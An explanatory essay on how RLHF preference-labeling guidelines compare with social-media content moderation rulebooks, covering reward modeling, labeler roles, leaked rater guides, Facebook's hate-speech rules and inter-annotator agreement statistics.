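# What preference-labeling guidelines can learn from the governance of content moderation rulebooks

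## How preference labeling and content moderation work

Preference labeling means comparing two or more answers that an AI chatbot has given to the same prompt and recording which is better. AI companies pay people, called labelers, to do this, and increasingly use AI models too. Labelers follow a written guideline, and each judgment they record is a preference label. Companies use the labels to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then use the scores to train the chatbot. The guideline's criteria, and how faithfully labelers apply them, therefore affect how the chatbot talks to everyone who uses it.

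Content moderation is older than preference labeling. Social media platforms employ thousands of moderators to decide whether users' posts break the rules. Moderators work from a rulebook made up of the platform's public standards and a longer set of internal instructions. Platforms have done this for more than fifteen years, and journalists and researchers have documented much of what went wrong. Companies that write labeling guidelines face some of the same problems, but there is much less public information about their work. How much they can learn from moderation depends on how similar the two jobs are.

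### From a prompt to a trained chatbot

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and a model at that stage continues a prompt instead of answering it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences. Part of that further training uses preference labels, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

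*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) breaks the method into four steps. Labelers rank possible answers by some criterion, such as helpfulness. If several labelers ranked the same answers, the company combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. It then trains a reward model on the results to score answers. Finally, it adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

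Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to sleep better. The chatbot produces answer A, a few plain sentences about regular hours and caffeine, and answer B, a full page with headings and bullet points. A labeler reads both, applies the guideline and picks A, and that choice is one preference label. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), labelers generally receive detailed instructions on which styles or values to favor, but companies do not always document or share how they choose these.

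To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score that the reward model gives answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that labelers will pick A about 73 times in 100. Training then compares this prediction with the label using a penalty, which *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives as −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected one). The penalty is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total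 penalty over all the labels.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73 percent, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of rival answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measure. It adds that real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguity, the labeler's expertise and the wording of the task instructions. The formula doesn't represent any of these separately. If 27 labelers in 100 choose B because they misread the guideline, the reward model learns the same gap as if they had read it correctly and preferred B.

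Some companies skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference labels, a common alternative called direct preference optimization. The guideline still determines which responses the labels favor, and Coyne notes that almost all of his analysis applies to this method as well.

Preference labels are also only one part of how a modern chatbot is trained. Lambert divides the training that follows text prediction into three parts: learning to follow instructions from examples, learning from preferences, and practicing on tasks whose answers a program can verify. He credits the preference stage mainly with style and with subtle qualities that are hard to measure. If he is right, labeling guidelines matter most for questions whose answers can't be checked independently.

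### Project Lily

OpenAI currently uses hundreds of contractors for a project of this kind to improve ChatGPT's answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) described the project in September, based on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels, real user prompts and the rating system itself, as well as a conversation with a person who works with the prompts.

A contractor opens a dashboard and chooses a task. The screen shows a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, but no username. A summary of the user's past requests to the chatbot sometimes appears above the prompt, and it can include where the person may live. The contractor reads the prompt, summarizes what they think the user wants, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. Under the guides, contractors must escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise possible safety concerns. OpenAI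 told Cox that it filters conversations for personal details beforehand, and acknowledged that some get through. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed to him that it also uses human review to improve its models.

The textbook version of the method doesn't include a written summary. When two labelers rate the same answer differently, they may disagree about what the user was asking for, and their summaries would let a supervisor see that. The ratings also give more information than a bare choice between answers. OpenAI can compare two answers' ratings to get a preference label if it wants one, and the critique records what was wrong with each answer on its own.

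### From a reported post to an audited decision

Much of the evidence on moderation comes from Facebook. Silver, then the company's vice president of operations, described the process in a 2018 post, *Hard Questions*. When a user reports a post, software routes the report to a team according to its language or the type of violation. Each moderator works through a queue of reported posts one at a time, sometimes with extra context such as the comments underneath, since the same word may be a slur in one person's post and a term of pride in another's. Moderators can escalate a post to specialists. Every week Facebook audits a sample of decisions, and it also audits the auditors. In theory, Silver wrote, two people reviewing the same posts "would always make the same decision".

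*The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019), an article in The Verge, describes the same process from a moderator's point of view. At a site in Phoenix, Arizona, about 1,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram for Cognizant, an outsourcing company. Moderators used a program called the Single Review Tool, which presented posts in no particular order, so a racist joke could be followed by a video of a murder. For each post, they decided whether it broke the standards and, if so, which rule it broke. Removing the right post for the wrong reason counted as an error. One moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, spent less than 30 seconds on each item and handled up to 400 a day. Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of his roughly 1,500 decisions for audit. A second Cognizant employee reviewed them, and full-time Facebook staff checked some of that employee's reviews.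 The audit produced an accuracy score.

The two accounts agree on the procedure but differ on how much pressure moderators faced to work quickly. Silver wrote that moderators had no quotas and that Facebook encouraged them to take the time they needed. Newton found no quota in Phoenix either, but managers there tracked output and asked Miguel to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s.

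For his article, Newton interviewed a dozen current and former Cognizant employees over three months. All had signed non-disclosure agreements, and he gave them pseudonyms. One executive from Cognizant and one from Facebook spoke under their own names. Twelve people out of a thousand are too few to show how common a grievance was. Their accounts of how the tool, the queue and the audits worked are more reliable, because these were the same for everyone on the floor, and Silver's post supports most of what they said about them.

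### GlobalLogic's raters

The most detailed reporting on a labeling workplace covers GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Its workers, whom the company calls raters, judge answers from Google's AI products, including the chatbot Gemini. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reported that there were about 1,400 raters in May 2025, down from 1,800 in January. Pay started at $16 an hour, or $20 for "super raters", most of whom held a master's degree or a doctorate. More layoffs followed that August. Over 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, and GlobalLogic's workers were the largest group, according to a WIRED report cited by Goreja in Business Standard.

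Raters do more than choose between two answers. Ricardo Levario, who came to GlobalLogic after almost a decade in elementary schools, told Fraizer that he graded answers, rewrote them and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. Another rater, Hayes Hightower Cooper, described his tasks in The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*, published in 2024. He rated answers on grammar, clarity and sensitivity, among other measures. One prompt asked which of two cricketers was better, and Gemini chose one for his batting average and later the other for matches won. For other prompts, such as "Are straight people okay?", raters did what they called a "trust and safety" reading to make sure the reply was appropriate.

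All of this reporting depends heavily on workers' accounts. Fraizer drew on named employees, a union organizer and recordings of managers during a labor dispute in which two of the main sources had been fired; GlobalLogic declined to comment. The Monitor spoke to half a dozen people who had worked there and drew on written testimony from others. The Guardian published a further investigation in September 2025, based on interviews with raters. Tangermann summarized its findings, including tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines, in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* for the magazine Futurism. Three outlets, working at different times, heard similar complaints about pay and pace, so the union campaign probably did not produce them.

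Google told Engadget in December 2024 that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work (*Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*). It gave The Guardian much the same answer nine months later. Levario's description of his job suggests otherwise. Both accounts could be accurate if some tasks are used for evaluation and others for training. In either case, GlobalLogic is good evidence of how people apply rating guidelines under pressure, though not of what any particular reward model learned from them.

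### One industry, two kinds of decision

The same companies often do both kinds of work. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) names Accenture, TaskUs and Cognizant, which ran the Phoenix site, among the outsourcing firms that manage both moderation and data labeling. Fraizer notes that the Kenyan contractors whom OpenAI paid to identify violent and abusive material also rated content for Meta, Facebook's parent company. At GlobalLogic the jobs sometimes merge. Rachael Sawyer, hired as a "generalist rater", ended up working on hateful and violent material, and told The Guardian that neither her job title nor its description had mentioned content moderation. When the vendor and even the worker are the same, methods of training and supervision can easily pass from one job to the other. It is less certain that they suit the second job, because the decisions differ.

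A moderator judges one post against a fixed standard, while a labeler usually compares two answers, which may both be good or both be bad. For a question about chemotherapy, one answer might be accurate but cold, and the other kind but slightly wrong. Rules against errors and in favor of warmth don't settle which answer is better, so unless the guideline ranks accuracy against warmth, the labeler has to. Moderation rulebooks also involve hard trade-offs, but the people who write them can resolve these in advance when they set the standard. The difference is smaller when labelers grade each answer separately, as they do at GlobalLogic and in part of Project Lily.

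Mistakes in content moderation are easier to notice than mistakes in preference labeling. When a moderator removes a post, its author can see that it is gone. Some authors get so angry that the Phoenix site posted guards to watch for users who might confront moderators, but these reactions also bring errors to light. In preference labeling, the person who wrote the prompt will probably never learn that a contractor read it. The label eventually affects future users, but it is one of thousands that each affect them very slightly, so none of them can identify the decision that went wrong.

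Mistakes are also harder to undo in preference labeling than in most content moderation. Facebook once removed a post that quoted the Declaration of Independence because the passage contained the phrase "Indian savages", and later made an exception for it. Restoring a post like that leaves every other decision unchanged. A preference label, however, takes effect only through a reward model trained on a whole dataset, which contained 15,000 labels in experiments by Min and colleagues. They used influence functions, which estimate how a reward model's errors on a chosen set of test cases would change if one training label counted for slightly more. Even for a rough estimate, they had to compress the data stored for each label from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Influence functions only estimate a label's effect. To remove that effect, developers would have to retrain the model. Automatic moderation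 filters have the same problem, since platforms also train them on examples that people have labeled.

The same pooling makes isolated labeling errors fairly harmless but shared errors serious. If one label in ten is accidentally reversed in the pair where 73 percent of labelers choose A, A's share falls to about 68 percent and the gap between the scores shrinks from 1 to roughly 0.78, but A still ranks first. Min and colleagues list a preference for longer answers among the common biases. If an unclear guideline encourages that preference, the errors favor the longer answer in every pair where the lengths differ, and enough of them will rank B first if B is longer.

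## Writing the rules and deciding whose judgment they express

Before a company can write a labeling guideline, it has to decide whose judgment the labels should express. Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a song that contains slurs. Answer A prints the lyrics in full, and answer B replaces the slurs with asterisks. A labeler told to "choose the better answer" could reasonably pick the one the company would want, the one most people would find acceptable, or the one the labeler personally thinks a chatbot should give. These readings can lead to different labels.

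### Three roles for a labeler

Coyne names three roles for labelers: extension, evidence and authority. In extension, labelers apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. A label that differs from what the designers would have picked is a mistake, and they can overrule it. In evidence, labelers know something that the designers don't, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct or what a particular community finds offensive. Designers who overrule these labels discard that information. In authority, labelers settle the question because of who they are, much as a legislature does. Designers then have a reason to follow the result even when they think it is wrong.

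Coyne doesn't think a lone contractor has any authority to decide how a chatbot behaves. A group might, if the company made it representative of the population, for example by choosing members at random, and agreed to accept its decisions.

The choice of role affects whom a company should hire, what it should ask them, how it should check their work and how it should combine their answers. Companies check labels in two main ways. They compare them with gold labels, which are answers that the rule-writers fixed in advance, or they measure agreement, meaning how often two labelers judge the same item alike. Coyne's recommendations differ for each role:

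| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold labels or agreement | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the percentage on each side |
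| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

Agreement among labelers is a good sign in only some of these rows. If 60 percent of the public would object to answer A, a representative sample of labelers will split 60 to 40. Training them until they agreed would destroy the information the company hired them to provide. Taking a majority vote would also destroy it, because the result would record the 60 percent as 100 percent.

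Some combinations of roles are self-defeating. If a company recruits a cross-section of the public and then drops the people who disagree with its staff, the labels no longer represent the public, and the company has chosen an inefficient way to reproduce its staff's judgment. Coyne thinks extension and authority can't be combined at all, because gold labels, worked examples and overrides suppress the independence that gives a representative group its standing. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since matching the designers' opinion is a different goal from finding the truth. He allows one exception, when the designers want the labels to be factually correct. They should then hire people for their knowledge and stop testing whether they resemble the designers. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People accept a jury's verdict both because jurors are fairly likely to find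 the truth and because a court chose them at random.

Companies can also mix the roles by accident. OpenAI told the labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A labeler could reasonably wonder whether "harmless" meant harmless according to OpenAI's policy, public opinion or the labeler's own judgment. If labelers guess differently, the reward model learns from a mix of all three standards. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why labelers so often disagree, which is plausible, but he doesn't test it. He also warns that a company may advertise its labels as the judgment of experts or the public while keeping the power to overrule them, and so appear to share responsibility for harm it still controls.

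Coyne proposes dividing the work by subject. A company may fairly decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, but people with relevant knowledge should judge medication doses, and a sample of the community should judge offensiveness. He would have a representative group decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, because refusing to answer is a political choice even though the question has a factual answer. Coyne concedes that someone must still decide how much each set of labels counts when they conflict, but he replies that a single set of labels already contains such a weighting that nobody chose. The reply is fair, but it doesn't make the guideline's hardest cases easier, such as an accurate answer that offends people.

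### Facebook's move from standards to rules

Facebook's policy staff wanted a post to get the same decision whoever reviewed it, which left no room for a moderator's own expertise or standing. This goal later produced a detailed rulebook, but the company didn't begin with one.

Lawyers distinguish between standards and rules. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, and a limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule. A standard states the purpose and leaves its application to judgment, so it can fit unusual cases, but two officers may apply it differently. A rule is easy to apply and gives the same result every time, even when that result makes no sense.

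In 2008 Facebook's moderators worked from a single page. *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017), which draws on internal documents, reports that the page listed material such as nudity and Hitler and ended with an instruction to take down "anything else that makes you feel uncomfortable". This pure standard worked tolerably while most moderators sat in one California office and resembled the American college students who used the site.

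From 2009, as its users spread across the world, Facebook opened review teams abroad and began to outsource the work. Dave Willner, who joined the content team in 2008 and reviewed about 15,000 photos a day, concluded that the page of rules wasn't rigorous enough, because forty people told to delete racist posts would not agree on which posts were racist. He and his colleagues therefore replaced value words with features that a stranger could check. In his comparison, anyone can find photos of orange hats, but a moderator can't reliably find photos of ugly clothes. Under the team's rule for threats of violence, moderators removed a post if it specified any three of a time, a place, a method and a target. When Willner left in 2013, the rulebook had reached 15,000 words.

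YouTube's rules grew in the same way. In 2006, ten people moderated the site using a one-page list of bullet points. Within months the list had become a six-page booklet. As uploads multiplied and the company outsourced moderation, it grew into a long series of rules and exceptions.

Time pressure also favored concrete rules over moderators' judgment. In *Inside Facebook's Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* (2019), moderators told The New York Times that they had eight to ten seconds for each post. Nobody can weigh the purpose of a hate speech policy in that time, though most people can check whether a post names a target. The rulebook moved discretion from moderators to several dozen Facebook employees, mostly young engineers and lawyers, who met every other Tuesday morning to set the rules.

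### What the detailed rules cost

One of the slides that Angwin and Grassegger obtained was used to train moderators in the hate speech policy. It listed female drivers, black children and white men, and moderators were supposed to pick white men as the group the policy protected.

The answer follows from two rules. Facebook removed attacks on people based on "protected categories" such as race, sex and religion. A group defined by two protected traits was also protected, but adding an unprotected trait turned it into a "subset", which users could attack much more freely. White men were protected because race and sex were both on the list, while black children and female drivers were subsets because age and driving were not. A person familiar with the decision told the reporters that subgroups such as female drivers had not seemed especially sensitive, and that the default was to allow speech.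 Someone at Facebook must have noticed that the result was surprising, since it was chosen as a training question.

Moderators applied the same logic to real posts. They left up one in which US congressman Clay Higgins wrote "Kill them all" about "radicalized" Muslims, because "radicalized" made his targets a subset of Muslims. Facebook removed a post by the poet Didi Delgado that said all white people are racist, and disabled her account for seven days. It also created a half-protected category for migrants, so users could call them "filthy" but not "filth".

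After the article appeared, Facebook added age to the list, which fixed the problem on the slide but did not change the subset rule. In a follow-up, *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, ProPublica pointed out that users could still attack poor children, beautiful women or Indian taxi drivers.

ProPublica also asked Facebook to explain its handling of 49 posts that readers thought moderators had misjudged. Facebook admitted mistakes on 22 and defended 19. For the other eight, it either had never reviewed the post or lacked the information to respond. Because readers chose which complaints to send in, the cases can't show how often moderators erred, but they do show two kinds of failure. Moderators misapplied the rules in the 22 cases, while in the 19 Facebook stood by results that readers thought were wrong. One of the 19 was a photo that mocked a black man with racist stereotypes,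 which stayed up because it contained no explicit attack on a protected group. Better training could have reduced the first kind of failure, but it would only have made moderators produce the second more consistently.

Detail also made the rulebook hard to keep correct. An employee who worried about Facebook's power gave The New York Times more than 1,400 pages of it, spread across dozens of unorganized PowerPoint presentations and Excel spreadsheets with no master file. The hate speech guidelines alone ran to about 200 pages, with three tiers of severity and a list of six "designated dehumanizing comparisons". Facebook told the newspaper that the files were only for training and that it had since updated some of them, but moderators said they used the files every day.

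Some pages were wrong. The file on the Balkans described Ratko Mladic, a Bosnian war criminal, as a fugitive seven years after his arrest, and one slide called him "Rodney Young", apparently because of Google Translate. In India, Facebook told moderators to flag as illegal any post that degraded an entire religion, but the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun said the law prohibits blasphemy only in certain conditions. In a worse mistake, the company's guidelines for Myanmar told moderators to leave up posts supporting Ma Ba Tha, an extremist group, even though employees cited their ban on praise for the group as proof of Facebook's competence. Facebook corrected the instruction only after the newspaper asked about it.

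A carelessly written rule affects more decisions than a careless moderator does, because every moderator who follows the rule repeats the mistake. Facebook also told moderators to apply the rules without second-guessing them, and they had few ways to report a rule that didn't work. Brian Fishman, a counterterrorism expert at Facebook, thought the company should consider leaving more decisions to moderators, who might understand local politics better than headquarters did.

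### How AI companies have written their guidelines

The early guidelines for chatbots gave labelers very different amounts of room for their own judgment. In the InstructGPT paper, published in 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions, answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room, and preferred applicants whose judgments matched their own. Coyne calls this a clear case of extension, but finds it odd that OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could recognize speech that was sensitive for different groups. That question would make sense if OpenAI wanted labelers' knowledge and not just their resemblance to its staff. In a 2019 project, OpenAI's researchers also gave labelers about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves. Such examples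 can convey a preference that the researchers might struggle to put into words.

Anthropic chose nearly the opposite design for the helpful-and-harmless data it also published in 2022. Its researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. Coyne classes this as evidence, though he notes that Anthropic's staff discussed hard cases with workers on Slack, which would have pulled the workers' judgments toward their own.

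For Sparrow, a chatbot from the same year, DeepMind split the question up by asking labelers whether an answer had violated particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Coyne counts this as evidence too, because whether an answer contains financial advice is close to a matter of fact. But DeepMind decided that financial advice was a fault. Sparrow therefore fits better under the exception Coyne allows, in which labelers supply facts and the designers' preferences determine which facts count. Moderators who checked posts for a time, a place, a method and a target were in the same position.

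For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta used one guideline for helpfulness and another for safety, and trained a separate reward model on each set of labels. In the safety comparisons, labelers also marked whether each answer was safe. Meta left out pairs in which a labeler had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer the safer answer. This kind of override belongs to extension, and it meant that Meta made the hardest trade-off instead of the labelers.

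Evidence about more recent guidelines comes mostly from leaks. In 2025 the magazine Inc. found a set of safety guidelines belonging to Surge AI, a labeling company whose clients include Google and OpenAI. According to Futurism, the guidelines covered topics including medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence, all of which a platform's community standards could also cover. Surge took the document offline and told Inc. that it was several years old and purely for internal research, but it had been updated in July 2024, about a year before that statement.

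The most recent of these documents are the instruction guides for OpenAI's Project Lily, which Cox described in September 2026. InstructGPT's researchers tried to narrow labelers' discretion by choosing people who thought as they did. Project Lily leaves its contractors a good deal of discretion, but their written summaries and critiques record how they used it.

### Measuring discretion

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much room labelers have and what they do with it. They define discretion as the latitude that labelers have to judge which answer is better. Their method starts from a list of principles and checks, for each pair of answers, which answer each principle favors. There are three possible results:

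- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer and none favors the other. The labeler has nothing to decide.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favors each answer. If a user has a headache, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" does more to refer the user to an expert. The labeler has to choose between principles.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer. The labeler can choose freely, and the principles can't explain the choice.

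The researchers applied this to 2,354 test pairs from the harmlessness part of hh-rlhf, which Anthropic's workers had labeled in 2022, and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from a team at Peking University. Both datasets are public, but neither came with a full list of the principles behind it, so the researchers used 21 from a separate project, Collective Constitutional AI. These included being as helpful as possible and avoiding racist or sexist remarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair better fitted each principle, or whether neither clearly did. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and discarded the few cases in which the order changed its judgment.

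Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. The rest were cases of consensus or indifference. The researchers calculated how often labelers chose against a consensus of the principles, which they call arbitrariness. It was 28.9 percent for hh-rlhf and 14.4 percent for the overall preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF.

"Arbitrariness" is too strong a word for the hh-rlhf result. Anthropic asked its workers to use their own idea of harmlessness, and they never saw these 21 principles. A worker with a different but coherent idea of harm would be counted as arbitrary, and so would one who was right when GPT-4o was wrong. A consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 favor neither answer. The 28.9 percent therefore combines carelessness, errors by GPT-4o and honest differences of opinion in unknown proportions. Still, someone who took the 21 principles as a description of the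 dataset would be wrong about more than a quarter of the pairs on which there was a consensus.

For pairs in conflict, the researchers worked out which principles labelers put first. They gave each principle *c* a weight *w* and chose the weights that best fit the formula

P(labeler sides with *c* over *c′*) = σ(*w_c* − *w_c′*),

which uses the same function σ that turns reward scores into probabilities. In hh-rlhf, the highest weights went to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came near the bottom, as one would expect in data about avoiding harm. No principle won every conflict.

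To test whether models had picked up these priorities, the researchers trained reward models on each dataset, used them to train two small chatbots, and then had every model judge the test pairs. They compared rankings of the principles by the share of principle pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. Identical rankings score 0 percent, and unrelated ones average about 50 percent. In the table, arrows run from before to after training with the reward model.

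| Judge | Went against consensus, hh-rlhf | Went against consensus, PKU | Ranking differed from labelers', hh-rlhf | Ranking differed from labelers', PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labelers | 28.9% | 14.4% | | |
| Reward models trained for the study | 22–23% | 13–14% | 14–21% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B | 66% → 67% | 48% → 50% | 69% → 71% | 51% → 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% → 9% | 59% → 60% | 39% → 44% | 42% → 48% |
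| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 8% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 7% | 37% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% | 35% | 25% |

The reward models reproduced the labelers' priorities fairly well. They also went against the consensus almost as often as the labelers did, so they largely learned whatever the labelers were doing in those cases, and the guideline's gaps became part of the training signal. GPT-4o went against the consensus only 1 percent of the time, but this means very little because GPT-4o also determined what the consensus was.

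The chatbots' rankings moved no closer to the labelers' after training, and Buyl and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback may not be enough to pass on human discretion. The evidence for this is weaker than for their findings on reward models. Training changes the answers a chatbot writes, but in the test it had to pick between two answers written by other models, which small models often do poorly. Llama's 66 percent is worse than flipping a coin, and Mistral's jump from 8 percent on one dataset to 59 on the other is hard to explain as a difference in values. The wide error margins on hh-rlhf also suggest that both models gave no preference for most pairs of answers.

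Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a chatbot also exercises discretion when it asks a clarifying question, gives a partial answer or refuses, and that a test on fixed pairs can't show how often it does any of these. He derives a limit on how far such a test can mislead, which depends on how much the fixed answers differ from those the chatbot would write itself. Nobody measured that difference for the small chatbots in this study.

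### Whether more detail removes discretion

A longer guideline is a natural response to all this, and the two datasets seem at first to support it. The PKU team gave labelers 19 categories of harm, defined a safe answer as one clear of all 19, and required them to rank safe answers above unsafe ones. Anthropic's workers had no such list and went against the consensus twice as often.

But the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and labelers, any of which could account for the gap. A comparison within PKU-SafeRLHF avoids some of these problems. Labelers went against the consensus in 14.0 percent of cases when they judged safety, where they had the list, and in 20.0 percent when they judged helpfulness, where they had only general criteria such as clarity and relevance. This doesn't settle the matter either, because many of the 21 principles concern harm, and a labeler whose task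 is to ignore harm and reward helpfulness will naturally go against them.

Buyl and colleagues doubt that rewriting the principles can remove discretion. They argue that adding principles should leave fewer pairs that none of them covers, but creates more chances for two principles to conflict. Making each principle narrower should reduce conflicts but leave more pairs uncovered. They tested only one list, so they have not measured these effects. Razeghi goes further, arguing from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, that no list can remove discretion because someone must always decide which features of a case are relevant to a general principle.

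An example shows how the trade works. Suppose a guideline contains the instruction "On health questions, prefer the more responsible answer." Labelers disagree about what is responsible, so the company replaces it with a rule:

*If the user reports a symptom, prefer the answer that tells them to see a doctor. If the user reports no symptom, prefer the answer that deals with the question directly. Example: a user gets chest pain when climbing stairs. Answer A gives a list of heartburn remedies. Answer B tells the user to see a doctor today. Choose B.*

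The rule improves the labels for chest pain. Under the vague wording, some labelers would choose A because it is thorough and reassuring, and they may not know that pain on exertion can be a sign of heart disease. The company knows this and uses the rule to tell them.

Now suppose a user has felt tired since the clocks went forward. Answer A explains that this usually passes within days and suggests getting some morning light. Answer B only tells the user to see a doctor. Most people would call A more responsible, but tiredness is a symptom, so a labeler who follows the rule must choose B. Enough labels like this would teach the chatbot to send people to the doctor for every symptom.

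The rule does the most damage in a third case. A user's friend took twenty paracetamol tablets last night, feels fine and wants to know whether he can drive. Answer A tells him to go ahead if he feels alert. Answer B tells him to go to a hospital now, because an overdose can damage the liver before he feels ill. The rule favors A because the user has reported no symptom and A answers the question directly. Under the vague wording, any labeler who knew this about paracetamol would choose B.

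The company could add an exception for poisoning, which would cover the tablets but not a toddler who has swallowed a button battery and is playing happily. Replacing "symptom" with "serious risk" would cover both, but labelers would then have to use their own judgment about what counts as serious. Facebook faced the same choice when it added age to its protected categories, which fixed the case that had embarrassed it but left the underlying rule in place. If both answers tell the user to see a doctor, the labeler has to choose between them on other grounds, however detailed the rule is.

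A mistaken rule also does more damage to reward data than an ambiguous standard does. Suppose that, under the vague wording, 70 labelers in 100 choose the right answer in cases like the overdose. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns to score the right answer about 0.85 higher than the wrong one. If 95 in 100 follow the mistaken rule instead, agreement rises, but the model learns to score the *wrong* answer about 2.9 higher, which makes the chatbot more dangerous.

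In content moderation, if 30 in 100 moderators get a type of post wrong, 30 in 100 users get the wrong decision, and people who posted the same thing are treated differently. Facebook therefore had good reason to value uniformity for its own sake. A company that trains a reward model can tolerate more disagreement among labelers, as long as most of them prefer the better response. If labelers share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, a rule against rewarding length for its own sake could help.

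A detailed rule is therefore most justified where the rule-writers know something that labelers tend to miss, as with chest pain on the stairs. Where labelers can see things that the rule-writers didn't foresee, a company does better to state the purpose and give examples on both sides of the line, including one in which the obvious cue misleads. A guideline can combine the two approaches by stating each rule's purpose next to the rule. A labeler who knows that the health rule exists to get people in danger to a doctor in time has grounds to report the overdose case instead of choosing answer A.

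## Keeping workers consistent and measuring it

A company needs to know whether its workers apply its guidelines consistently. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two workers make the same decision. The result is easy to misread, because even careless workers agree most of the time when one decision is much more common than the other.

### Agreement beyond chance

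Suppose two workers check the same 100 chatbot answers for dangerous medical advice. Each flags 10 answers, and they have 5 flags in common:

| | Worker 2 flags | Worker 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker 1 flags** | 5 | 5 |
| **Worker 1 passes** | 5 | 85 |

Both workers flagged 5 of the 100 answers and neither flagged 85, so they agree on 90 percent. But nearly all of that agreement comes from the 85, and each worker passed half of the answers that the other thought dangerous.

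Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the result with what would happen if each worker flagged 10 answers at random. Both would flag an answer 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time and both would pass it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time, so they would agree on 82 percent by luck. Kappa is the share of the remaining 18 points that the workers achieved:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

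A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), one person accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5 percent of the time, but kappa was 0. They disagreed about the only item that either rejected, so the data contain no evidence that they would recognize the same problems.

Other statistics use the same formula but estimate chance differently. Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of workers and missing labels. Gwet's AC1 is less sensitive to rare categories, and for the two workers above it is 0.88, twice their kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that each estimate of chance depends on a model of how people would label if they had nothing to agree about, and cites a warning that switching from kappa to AC1 changes what is measured. A company should therefore choose its statistic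 before it sees the results.

Rare categories matter less in preference labeling. If the company shuffles the order of the two answers, each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50 percent and kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate, minus one. Two labelers who agree on 72 percent of pairs have a kappa of 0.44, the same as the two workers who agreed on 90 percent of their decisions. A manager who moved from a moderation team to a labeling team might see the lower percent agreement and wrongly conclude that standards had fallen.

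Allowing ties makes it unclear what counts as agreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared pairs of research ideas and could declare a tie. Two people gave the same verdict only 44 percent of the time, but chose opposite winners in just 10 percent of cases. A paper could base its agreement rate on either figure.

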